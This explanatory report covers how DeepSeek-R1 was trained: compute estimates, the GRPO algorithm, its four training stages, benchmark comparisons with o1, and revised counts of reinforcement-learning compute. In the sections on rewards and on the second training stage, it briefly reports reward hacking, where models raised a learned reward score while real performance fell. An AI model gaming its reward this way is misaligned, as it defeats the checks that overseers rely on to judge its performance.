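# Reinforcement-learning compute behind DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gains

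## Training compute and what it is used to predict

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It works through a problem in writing before it answers, as did o1, OpenAI's first such "reasoning model", released four months earlier. DeepSeek made R1 by further training a model it already had, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that this extra training took 147,000 hours of graphics-processor time (GPU-hours), compared with about 2.66 million for the base model. Judging R1 by the base model's training compute would have placed it near DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model that DeepSeek made from the same base. On one mathematics exam, however, R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3 and 79.2% for o1.

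### Tokens, parameters and the stages of training

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers it uses to calculate how likely each possible next token is, and training adjusts them. Many models use every parameter to process every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most parameters sit in blocks called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. According to a newsletter analysis of R1 by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, one shared expert processes every token, and only 8 of the 256 others are active for any given token. Across all layers, those 256 experts hold about 653 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Only 37 billion parameters, called the active parameters, process any given token, and the cost of running or training the model depends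 mainly on them.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model processes a large body of text and adjusts its parameters to better predict each next token. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The result is a base model, which can continue a text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

Everything after that is post-training, which by convention has two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts with good answers, which it learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a second model trained on human preferences or, for a mathematics problem with a known solution, from comparing the final answer with that solution.

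A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. Earlier models produced one if the user added a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". The developers of o1 and R1 used reinforcement learning to make the chain longer and better. Longer chains require more computation, since each reasoning token takes as much as an answer token.

Two tests appear throughout this literature. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a 15-problem exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing scores close to zero. GPQA is a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and developers mostly report results on its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The usual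 score on both tests is pass@1, the share of questions a model gets right in a single attempt. One lucky answer on AIME raises the score by nearly seven percentage points, so Guo and colleagues averaged over 64 attempts at each question.

### Counting floating-point operations

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number that models use. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a run. (FLOP per second, which looks confusingly similar, measures the speed of a chip.) The standard estimate needs only two facts about a model:

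training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the sum of 2 FLOP for the forward pass and about 4 for the backward pass, per active parameter per token. In the forward pass, each active parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, called backpropagation, calculates how each parameter should change. Generating text needs only the forward pass, so it takes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Reinforcement learning uses compute for both generation and training, because the model has to write the answers before training can use them.

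The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer, and DeepSeek-V3's form of it takes an unusually large amount. Epoch AI estimates that attention in V3 uses as much compute as all the parameter arithmetic once about 5,000 tokens have gone before, compared with about 50,000 for Meta's Llama 3 70B. Epoch AI therefore counts 4 FLOP per active parameter per generated token, instead of 2, when V3 writes answers of around 4,000 tokens.

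The rule works well for pretraining, where the stretches of text are shorter and attention takes less compute. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports V3's training compute as 250 billion FLOP per token. The rule gives 222 billion (six times 37 billion). For two models that use all their parameters, the rule gives 2,430 billion against the paper's 2,448 billion for Llama 405B, and 432 billion against 394 billion for Alibaba's Qwen-72B. The errors are at most 13% (own calculation), which is small compared with the other uncertainties in this field.

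### DeepSeek-V3 as a worked example

Training DeepSeek-V3 took an estimated 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using DeepSeek's figure of 250 billion FLOP per token gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP (own calculation). Either estimate is accurate enough for most purposes.

An analyst who does not know the parameters or the tokens can come at the total from the hardware:

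training compute = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak rate × utilisation

The peak rate is the number of FLOP per second that a chip could perform without delays. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the run achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Mixture-of-experts models involve more waiting than most because each token has to move between chips to reach its experts.

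The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with some functions reduced to comply with export rules. A total of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over those hours is about 343 trillion FLOP per second for each chip. Epoch AI compared this with a peak of 1,500 trillion and estimated utilisation at about 23%. That estimate needs correcting because it assumed the PCIe form of the H800, a plug-in card, while Zhao and colleagues state that DeepSeek used the faster SXM form. The peak also depends on the number format, because the chips work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers (FP8) as on 16-bit ones (BF16), and DeepSeek trained V3 largely in FP8.

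The table compares the same run with each peak rate. The peak rates are half the H100 figures that the University of Tübingen lists for its computing cluster, because the listed figures assume a special mode for sparse data. The H800 should have the same rates, since it differs from the H100 in having slower high-precision arithmetic and slower links between chips. The utilisation column is this report's own calculation.

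| Chip and number format | Peak, trillion FLOP per second | Utilisation at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, FP8 | 1,513 | 23% |
| SXM, FP8 | 1,979 | 17% |
| SXM, BF16 | 990 | 35% |

DeepSeek's engineers report 39% or 44% of the BF16 peak, depending on how they count attention. All of these percentages describe the same training run, but they are not interchangeable. Someone who applied DeepSeek's "about 40%" to the FP8 peak would get 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the true figure.

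When R1 came out, many people suspected that DeepSeek had understated what it spent. Epoch AI found that implausible, and a later paper by Zhao and colleagues supports Epoch's view. It reports a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours (own calculation), almost exactly the total declared in DeepSeek's earlier report. DeepSeek supplied both sets of numbers, so the match shows only that they are consistent. The declared total also leaves out earlier research and trial runs.

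The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, eleven times the 2.788 million that DeepSeek declared for all stages of V3's training. Post-training accounted for 5,000 of V3's hours, equal to 0.2% of its pretraining time. At that ratio, leaving out post-training barely changed the total, so it was natural for analysts to treat pretraining compute as the model's compute.

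### From compute to an expected score

To turn compute into an expected ability, an analyst collects models whose pretraining compute and benchmark scores are both known, plots score against the logarithm of compute, and fits a curve. In its simplest form this is a straight line:

expected score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Here *b* is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds to the score. The formula uses the logarithm of compute because equal multiples of compute, rather than equal amounts, tend to bring similar gains. Over a wide range of compute, an S-shaped curve fits better than a line, because scores cannot exceed 100% and, on a multiple-choice test, should not fall much below the guessing rate. To predict a new model's score, the analyst estimates its compute and reads the score off the fitted curve.

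Suppose, for illustration, that a test score rises 20 points with each tenfold increase in training compute. R1's extra training used about 5.5% as many GPU-hours as V3's pretraining. If those hours had gone into more pretraining at the same efficiency, the predicted gain would be about half a point.

Such a curve is useful to people outside a company. Benchmarking a model requires access to it, and the developer decides who gets access, when, and which scores to publish. Outsiders can sometimes estimate compute from a published model size, or from the number of chips in a data centre and the length of a run, even before the run has finished or begun. This is useful to forecasters and to governments deciding which models to examine. The amount of compute needed also affects who else could build a similar model. In a later newsletter essay on progress in AI software, Epoch AI gave the example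 of models good enough to help novices make biological weapons: how soon novices could train one themselves depends on how much compute it takes.

The essay is also frank about how loose the relation is. Better algorithms and better data move the whole curve to the left, so that a newer model reaches a given score with less compute. V3 is a case in point, since Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute and did clearly worse on benchmarks. Another is gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in 2025, which used about the same training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 and far outscored it on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Reading that difference off the curve for OpenAI's non-reasoning models, the essay puts the improvement at two to five times per year. (Applied to a single technique, the same conversion gives what researchers call its compute-equivalent gain.)

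A curve fitted to one year's models will underestimate the next year's unless the analyst corrects for the shift, and the size of that correction is very uncertain. Published estimates for pretraining, including their error bars, range from 1.1 to 300 times per year. There are few points to fit because developers often keep their compute secret and benchmarks soon become too easy to separate new models from old. The shift may also vary with the amount of compute. In one comparison cited in the essay, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. For post-training, there is too little public data to work out a trend, according to the essay.

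### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported single-attempt scores for o1 of 74.4% on the 2024 AIME and 77.3% on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4o, the company's general-purpose model at the time, scored 9.3% and 50.6%. The two models came out four months apart, and the 65-point gain on AIME was far larger than a pretraining curve would have predicted unless o1 had used vastly more pretraining compute, which OpenAI did not suggest.

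OpenAI credited o1's reasoning ability to reinforcement learning. The o1 system card, the safety document OpenAI published alongside the model, describes training "with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason using chain of thought". Two charts in the o1 announcement showed AIME accuracy rising steadily with the logarithm of compute, one for compute spent on reinforcement learning and the other for compute spent while answering. OpenAI added that the limits on scaling this method "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining".

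OpenAI gave no FLOP total for either axis. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter reported in *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* that the company had not disclosed the models' size, architecture or training. Outsiders therefore could not estimate compute from parameters and tokens, and they had no GPU-hour figures to use instead. The price of o1-preview, $60 per million output tokens against $15 for GPT-4o, was only weak evidence because it included an unknown profit margin. When R1 appeared at $2.20, Epoch AI attributed most of the price difference to OpenAI's markup. OpenAI also withheld the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary, citing competitive advantage among its reasons. In autumn 2024, outsiders could see that reinforcement learning had greatly improved the models' abilities but could not tell how much compute it had used.

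## How DeepSeek-R1 was trained and how close it came to o1

DeepSeek disclosed many of the kinds of details about its reasoning models that OpenAI had withheld about o1. It trained two such models from DeepSeek-V3-Base. It trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. R1, the main release, went through a longer series of training stages that reused R1-Zero's answers as training data. The January 2025 version of the paper omitted settings useful for estimating compute, such as the number of answers the model generated for each question. The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* includes them and has long appendices on data and testing.

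DeepSeek skipped the fine-tuning because its researchers suspected that human solutions would limit the model. One of their reasons was that people tend to leave out the checking and rethinking that got them to an answer.

### R1-Zero's training loop

A single training step works as follows:

1. The software draws 32 questions from the training set.
2. The model writes 16 answers to each question, reasoning included, which makes 512 answers.
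3. A program gives every answer a reward for being correct and for keeping to a required format.
4. The software compares each reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same question.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters so that answers above their group's average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 of these steps, using about 5.3 million rollouts (own calculation). A rollout is one complete answer, including the reasoning.

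The questions all had answers that a program could check. DeepSeek lists about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. These counts don't match DeepSeek's description of the run as 1.6 passes through the data, which at 32 questions a step implies 208,000 different questions, against 88,000 in the list (own calculation). The mismatch doesn't affect the number of rollouts, which depends only on the number of steps and the batch size.

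DeepSeek put each question into a short template instructing the model to reason first and then answer, with a pair of tags around each part. The template contained no advice on how to reason. According to Interconnects' newsletter analysis *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), the tags also solved the problem that base models tend to ramble and never produce the token that ends an answer.

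The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. For accuracy, a mathematics answer earned 1 if its final result matched the reference solution and 0 otherwise, while a compiler ran code against test cases. The format reward checked that the reasoning was between the designated tags. Training on automatic checks like these is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided neural reward models, which are separate networks trained to score answers. It found that over a long training run, the model learns to raise its score without answering better, a problem known as reward hacking, and that retraining the reward model takes more compute. DeepSeek also tried scoring each intermediate step of the reasoning, but abandoned this because it was hard to define a step and harder to check automatically whether a step was correct.

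### Scoring an answer against its group

The algorithm that turns rewards into updates is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). ("Policy" is the usual word in reinforcement learning for the model in training.) GRPO first converts each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better the answer did than the others in its group:

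Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer *i* and Aᵢ is its advantage.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers to a question are correct and that all 16 keep to the format. The format reward is the same for every answer and cancels out, leaving four rewards of 1 and twelve of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58, so the 16 advantages add up to zero.

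The size of the advantage depends on how rare success was, as the same calculation for other groups shows (own calculation):

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

A single success on a hard question, or a single failure on an easy one, therefore has a strong effect on the model. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the group. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, stressed in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the method needs a starting model that already guesses right some of the time. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, keeps a group only if at least one answer is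 correct and at least one is wrong, as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes.

Every token of an answer receives the same advantage. If a chain of thought includes dead ends before it reaches the right result, training makes those dead ends more likely too. Kambhampati argued from this that a reward based only on the outcome gives no grounds for believing the model has learned a sound procedure.

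### The clipped objective

With the advantages in hand, the software adjusts the parameters to increase the following quantity, averaged over many questions:

J = (1 ÷ G) × Σᵢ [ min(ρᵢ × Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × Dᵢ ]

ρᵢ = π_new(oᵢ | q) ÷ π_old(oᵢ | q)

Dᵢ = π_ref(oᵢ | q) ÷ π_new(oᵢ | q) − log(π_ref(oᵢ | q) ÷ π_new(oᵢ | q)) − 1

The symbols mean:

- q is the question, oᵢ is the *i*-th answer to it, and G is the number of answers in the group, here 16. The sum Σᵢ runs over all of them.
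- π(oᵢ | q) is the probability that a model gives to answer oᵢ when it sees question q. The labels stand for three copies of the model: "new" is the current one, "old" is the one that wrote the answers, and "ref" is a reference copy from earlier in training.
- ρᵢ is how many times likelier the answer has become since the model wrote it.
- clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) is ρᵢ held between a lower and an upper limit, and ε sets how far apart the limits are.
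- Dᵢ estimates how far the current model has moved from the reference copy, and β is the weight of that penalty.

The ratio ρᵢ is needed because R1-Zero did not generate new answers for every update. To save time, it generated 8,192 answers at once, 16 for each of 512 questions. The software split them at random into 16 batches and made one update with each. At the first update, the model was still the one that had generated the answers, so every ratio was 1. By the last, its parameters had changed 15 times, so the answers came from a slightly older version of the model. In *DeepSeekMath*, the model made only one update after each round of answers, so the ratios stayed at 1 and clipping had no effect.

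Clipping keeps any one answer from changing the model too much. A correct answer from the group in the worked example has an advantage of 1.73. If ε is 0.2 and earlier updates have already made this answer 1.5 times as likely, the unclipped term is 2.60 and the clipped term is 2.08. The formula uses the smaller term, which stays at 2.08 however much likelier the answer becomes, so the answer stops influencing the update. For wrong answers, the lower limit stops training from pushing an answer down once its probability has fallen far enough.

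DeepSeek used a much looser setting for R1's first reinforcement-learning stage. It set ε to 10, so clipping starts only once a correct answer has become eleven times as likely. The lower limit is then −9, which has no effect because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative (own calculation). DeepSeek found that a smaller ε cut off the learning signal from many tokens and hurt performance, while a larger one risked making training unstable.

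*DeepSeekMath* applies the formula to each token and averages over the answer, whereas *DeepSeek-R1* writes it for whole answers. The remark about tokens suggests that DeepSeek's software still worked token by token. That would make sense, because small changes multiply over thousands of tokens, so a ratio for the whole answer could vary widely.

The penalty β × Dᵢ is zero when the current model and the reference copy give an answer the same probability. DeepSeek kept the penalty weak in R1-Zero by setting β to 0.001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. Every 400 steps it also replaced the reference copy with the latest model, so the penalty slowed the model's drift but did not keep it close to DeepSeek-V3-Base. Later, *Reasoning Curriculum* dropped the penalty to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also left it out of an objective otherwise close to the 2024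 original.

### Doing without a value model

Before GRPO, the usual choice for language models was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which has the same clipped term. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, while PPO compares it with the output of a value model, a second network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer.

A value model is usually about as large as the model being trained. R1-Zero would have needed a second network of up to 671 billion parameters, held in the chips' memory and trained on the same tokens. By the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training it would take as much compute as updating the reasoning model (own calculation). GRPO avoids this by having the reasoning model write several answers to each question. These answers add little overhead, because the model trains on all of them.

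Value models also work poorly on long reasoning. A chain of thought may later contradict its early claims, so it is hard to predict from the opening whether the final answer will be right. PPO also usually subtracts its penalty for drift from the reward at every token. These deductions add up over a long answer, which may discourage long answers.

DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a small model with 2.4 billion active parameters. PPO's λ setting controls how much it relies on the value model's predictions partway through an answer. At 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. At 1.0, where it relies on those predictions least, it nearly matched GRPO. This suggests that GRPO achieves much the same result with fewer computing resources and less tuning, but isn't the source of R1's ability. In January 2025,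 Interconnects similarly guessed that DeepSeek chose GRPO mainly because its GRPO software was mature, and that the rewards and data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm.

### R1-Zero's results

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version published in *Nature*, reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The starting figure is for the raw base model, which people wouldn't normally use to answer exam questions. Compared with DeepSeek-V3, the gain to 77.9% is 39 points rather than 62 (own calculation).

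The rise was uneven. DeepSeek limited responses to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps, then raised the limit to 65,536, and both accuracy and average length jumped. The old limit probably cut off some attempts before they reached an answer, and those would have counted as failures. On MATH, which sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty, R1-Zero soon reached 90–95% on the three easiest levels and stayed there. On the hardest level, it rose from about 55% to 90% over the run.

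This was a long run by the standards of published work. Interconnects compared it with the training runs behind the open Tülu 3 models, which had usually lasted hundreds of steps, and suggested that R1-Zero's curves were still rising when DeepSeek stopped.

R1-Zero was rewarded only for correct answers and for using a pair of tags, and it was not a good assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, it scored 46.6%, below the base model's 58.6% and far below DeepSeek-V3's 86.1%.

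### The four stages of R1

To get a model that people would want to use, DeepSeek went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and trained it in four stages.

To build the cold-start data, DeepSeek had R1-Zero write several solutions to each of a few thousand questions, kept the correct and readable ones, and used DeepSeek-V3 to tidy them. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more examples in the same style, and people checked the output. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on this small dataset. The motive for this step was mostly commercial, since users find first-person reasoning more engaging. DeepSeek cautioned that the lifelike tone comes from how it engineered the model and may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

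**First reinforcement-learning stage.** The training loop was nearly the same as R1-Zero's, with 32 questions per step, 16 answers to each and a limit of 32,768 tokens. The paper does not give the number of steps. DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. In a trial on a smaller model, this reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores, but DeepSeek used it anyway to improve readability.

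**Rejection sampling and fine-tuning.** The model from the previous stage answered many questions several times each, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers (rejection sampling). It also discarded chains of thought with mixed languages or overlong paragraphs. DeepSeek-V3 checked answers that no simple rule could check by comparing them with the reference solutions. This produced about 600,000 reasoning samples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 others on subjects such as writing, factual questions and translation, many of them from DeepSeek-V3's own training. The 804,745 samples average 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total (own calculation), and three-quarters are mathematics or code.

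DeepSeek then started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it on this set for two to three passes. The parameter changes from the earlier reinforcement learning therefore did not carry over into R1. R1-Zero and the first reinforcement-learning stage contributed only text to R1's training.

The second reinforcement-learning stage took 1,700 steps. DeepSeek still used automatic checks for reasoning questions. For general requests, it used one reward model for helpfulness, trained on 66,000 pairs of responses that DeepSeek-V3 had ranked, and another for safety, trained on 106,000 labelled examples. It added the general requests and reward models only for the last 400 steps, because training with them for longer led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell.

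DeepSeek tested the model after each stage, and the table shows all scores as percentages. LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems, and Aider-Polyglot consists of code-editing tasks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another language model compares responses to everyday requests.

| Test | R1-Zero | After cold start | After first RL stage | After 800,000 samples | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
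| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The second reinforcement-learning stage mostly improved R1 as an assistant and added less than two points on AIME. R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond and on a Chinese high-school olympiad, where it got 78.8% against R1-Zero's 88.1%. The loss came at the cold start, after which the olympiad score was 58.0%. DeepSeek attributes the weaker reasoning at that point to the small size of the cold-start dataset. Later stages made up the whole loss on AIME but only part of it on the other two tests.

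### R1 beside DeepSeek-V3 and o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with o1-1217, the 17 December 2024 version of o1. Access to o1 from mainland China was difficult, so DeepSeek took the o1-1217 scores from OpenAI's reports. The table includes every measure for which DeepSeek lists scores for all three models. Scores are percentages except for the Codeforces figures, which rank a model against human competitors on a programming-contest site.

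| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 | o1-1217 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 88.5 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 91.6 | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |
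| LiveCodeBench | Contest programming | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces percentile | Contest programming | 58.7 | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| Codeforces rating | Contest programming | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) found o1 ahead of R1 on 6 of 11 shared benchmarks, counting the two Codeforces figures separately. If Codeforces is counted once, each model leads on 5 of 10 benchmarks by this report's own count.

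R1's leads over o1 are all under three points, and its 0.6-point lead on AIME is less than a tenth of one problem. o1 has larger leads of 17 points on SimpleQA, 8 on Aider-Polyglot and 4 on GPQA Diamond. R1 had matched o1 in competition mathematics and contest programming but was still behind in factual recall, science and code editing. Epoch AI expected o1 to be somewhat better overall because companies tend to publish benchmarks that favor their own models. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous responses, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on 24 January 2025, after an adjustment for style.

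R1's gains over DeepSeek-V3 were just as uneven. R1 gained 41 points on AIME, 30 on LiveCodeBench and nearly 900 rating points on Codeforces. V3 was already close to 90% on MMLU and DROP, which left little room for improvement. SimpleQA rose by only five points, unsurprisingly, since longer reasoning does not supply facts the model never learned. R1 did slightly worse than V3 on IF-Eval and on a Chinese test of factual knowledge. On software engineering, it gained seven points on SWE-bench Verified and four on Aider-Polyglot. DeepSeek attributes these small gains to having done little reinforcement learning on software tasks, because checking a fix takes a long time and slows training.

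### Contamination and new exams

A high score on a public exam means less if the questions were in the model's training data, so DeepSeek deleted any training text that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question or its solution. This removed about six million documents from the pretraining data in mathematics alone. DeepSeek also used only pre-2023 competitions as the source of mathematics questions for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

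DeepSeek acknowledges that such a filter does not catch paraphrases, and that benchmarks from before 2024 may be contaminated. The 2024 AIME may be too, because it took place early that year and the base model's data run to July 2024, so reworded discussions of the problems could have passed the filter. DeepSeek also used AIME as its main validation set while developing the method, so it chose among designs partly by how well they did on that exam. Kambhampati objects more broadly that no fixed set of questions can show whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or remembered it.

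The best evidence against memorization comes from DeepSeek's tests on the 2025 AIME, whose questions appeared after R1's training. R1 averaged 11.3 problems out of 15, or 75%, and o1 averaged 12.0, or 80%. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 3.3, or 22%, down from 39.2% on the 2024 exam. If R1's 2024 score had come mostly from memorized answers, it should have fallen at least as far as V3's. Instead, R1 lost about five points, and its lead over V3 grew from 41 points to 53 (own calculation).

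DeepSeek also assembled 366 problems from 93 mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them, and GPT-4o solved 24.7%. R1 was relatively strong in algebra and number theory and noticeably weaker in geometry and combinatorics.

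## How much compute the reinforcement learning took

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper described how R1 learned but gave neither the batch size nor the GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning. That month, Epoch AI estimated that the reinforcement learning took about a fifth as many FLOP as pretraining DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek published the batch size and GPU-hours in September, and these suggest that it took less than a hundredth of the pretraining FLOP.

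### Epoch AI's estimate of January 2025

The estimate is a single product:

RL compute = steps × questions per step × answers per question × tokens per answer × active parameters × FLOP per active parameter per token

Epoch AI took two of these numbers, about 8,000 training steps and an average answer of about 4,000 tokens, from charts in the January paper. The 37 billion active parameters were already public. The last factor was 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, made up of the 4 that V3 uses to generate each token at that length and another 4 for backpropagation. Epoch AI added nothing for attention in backpropagation because training processes a whole answer at once and can use a form of the calculation that takes less compute.

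That left the questions per step and the answers per question. Epoch AI borrowed both from DeepSeek's earlier work, where it found 1,024 questions and 64 answers to each:

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 18% of the roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to pretrain V3, a share Epoch AI later rounded to 20%. If the chips ran as efficiently as they had in pretraining, the reinforcement learning would have cost about $1 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

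Epoch AI checked the $1 million figure against DeepSeek's prices. The assumed batch size implies about 2 trillion generated tokens. DeepSeek normally charged $1.10 per million output tokens for V3, so generating them should have cost at most $2.2 million. At the discounted price of $0.30, it would have cost $600,000, which is roughly in line with $1 million once backpropagation is added. This was a fair test of the assumed efficiency, but it could not reveal a mistake in the batch size because both methods start from the same 2 trillion tokens.

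R1 also went through later stages, which the January paper described in less detail. Epoch AI thought the cost of fine-tuning was negligible and considered doubling the total to allow for more reinforcement learning. It kept its estimate of $1 million for everything after V3 because it thought the figure was about equally likely to be too high or too low. It called the batch size "the biggest source of uncertainty". If each step used 512 questions instead of 1,024, every cost estimate would halve.

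### The GPU-hours DeepSeek disclosed

*Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper in September 2025. In its supplement, Guo and colleagues list the GPU-hours for each part of the work and price them at an assumed rental rate of $2 per GPU-hour. The last column of the table compares these hours with the 2.664 million GPU-hours of V3's pretraining (own calculation).

| Part of the work | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour | Share of V3's pretraining GPU-hours |
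|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | 3.8% |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | 1.5% |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 | 5.5% |

The GPU-hours are consistent with the hardware DeepSeek describes. DeepSeek used 64 machines with 8 chips each, a quarter of the cluster that had trained V3. R1-Zero used those 512 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,376 GPU-hours, and R1 used them for about 80 hours, or 40,960 GPU-hours (own calculation).

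Researchers have since quoted these ratios as shares of compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts R1-Zero's training at 3.75% of its "pre-training compute", and the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts R1's post-training at about 5% of overall compute. Both are ratios of GPU-hours, and they overstate the ratios of FLOP because a chip did far less arithmetic in an hour of reinforcement learning than in an hour of pretraining.

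### Counting the operations again

The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the numbers that Epoch AI had to guess. The table applies Epoch AI's formula to them, and the totals in the last column were calculated for this report.

| Quantity | Epoch AI's estimate | With DeepSeek's disclosed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
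| Answers per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Rollouts in the whole run | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Average tokens per answer | 4,000 | 4,000 to 10,000 (assumed) |
| Tokens generated | 2.1 trillion | 21 to 53 billion |
| FLOP per active parameter per token | 8 | 8 to 10 |
| Total FLOP | 6.1 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²¹ to 2.0 × 10²² |

Epoch AI had worried that its batch size might be wrong, but its example allowed for an error of a factor of 2, and the actual error was a factor of 128. The cause may be that "batch size" is ambiguous. In the R1 paper, it means the number of answers per step, which was 512. Epoch AI took the batch size of 1,024 in DeepSeek's earlier work to mean the number of questions. If it meant the number of answers, Epoch AI should not have multiplied it by 64. Without that factor, its formula gives 9.7 × 10²¹ FLOP (own calculation), well inside the new range.

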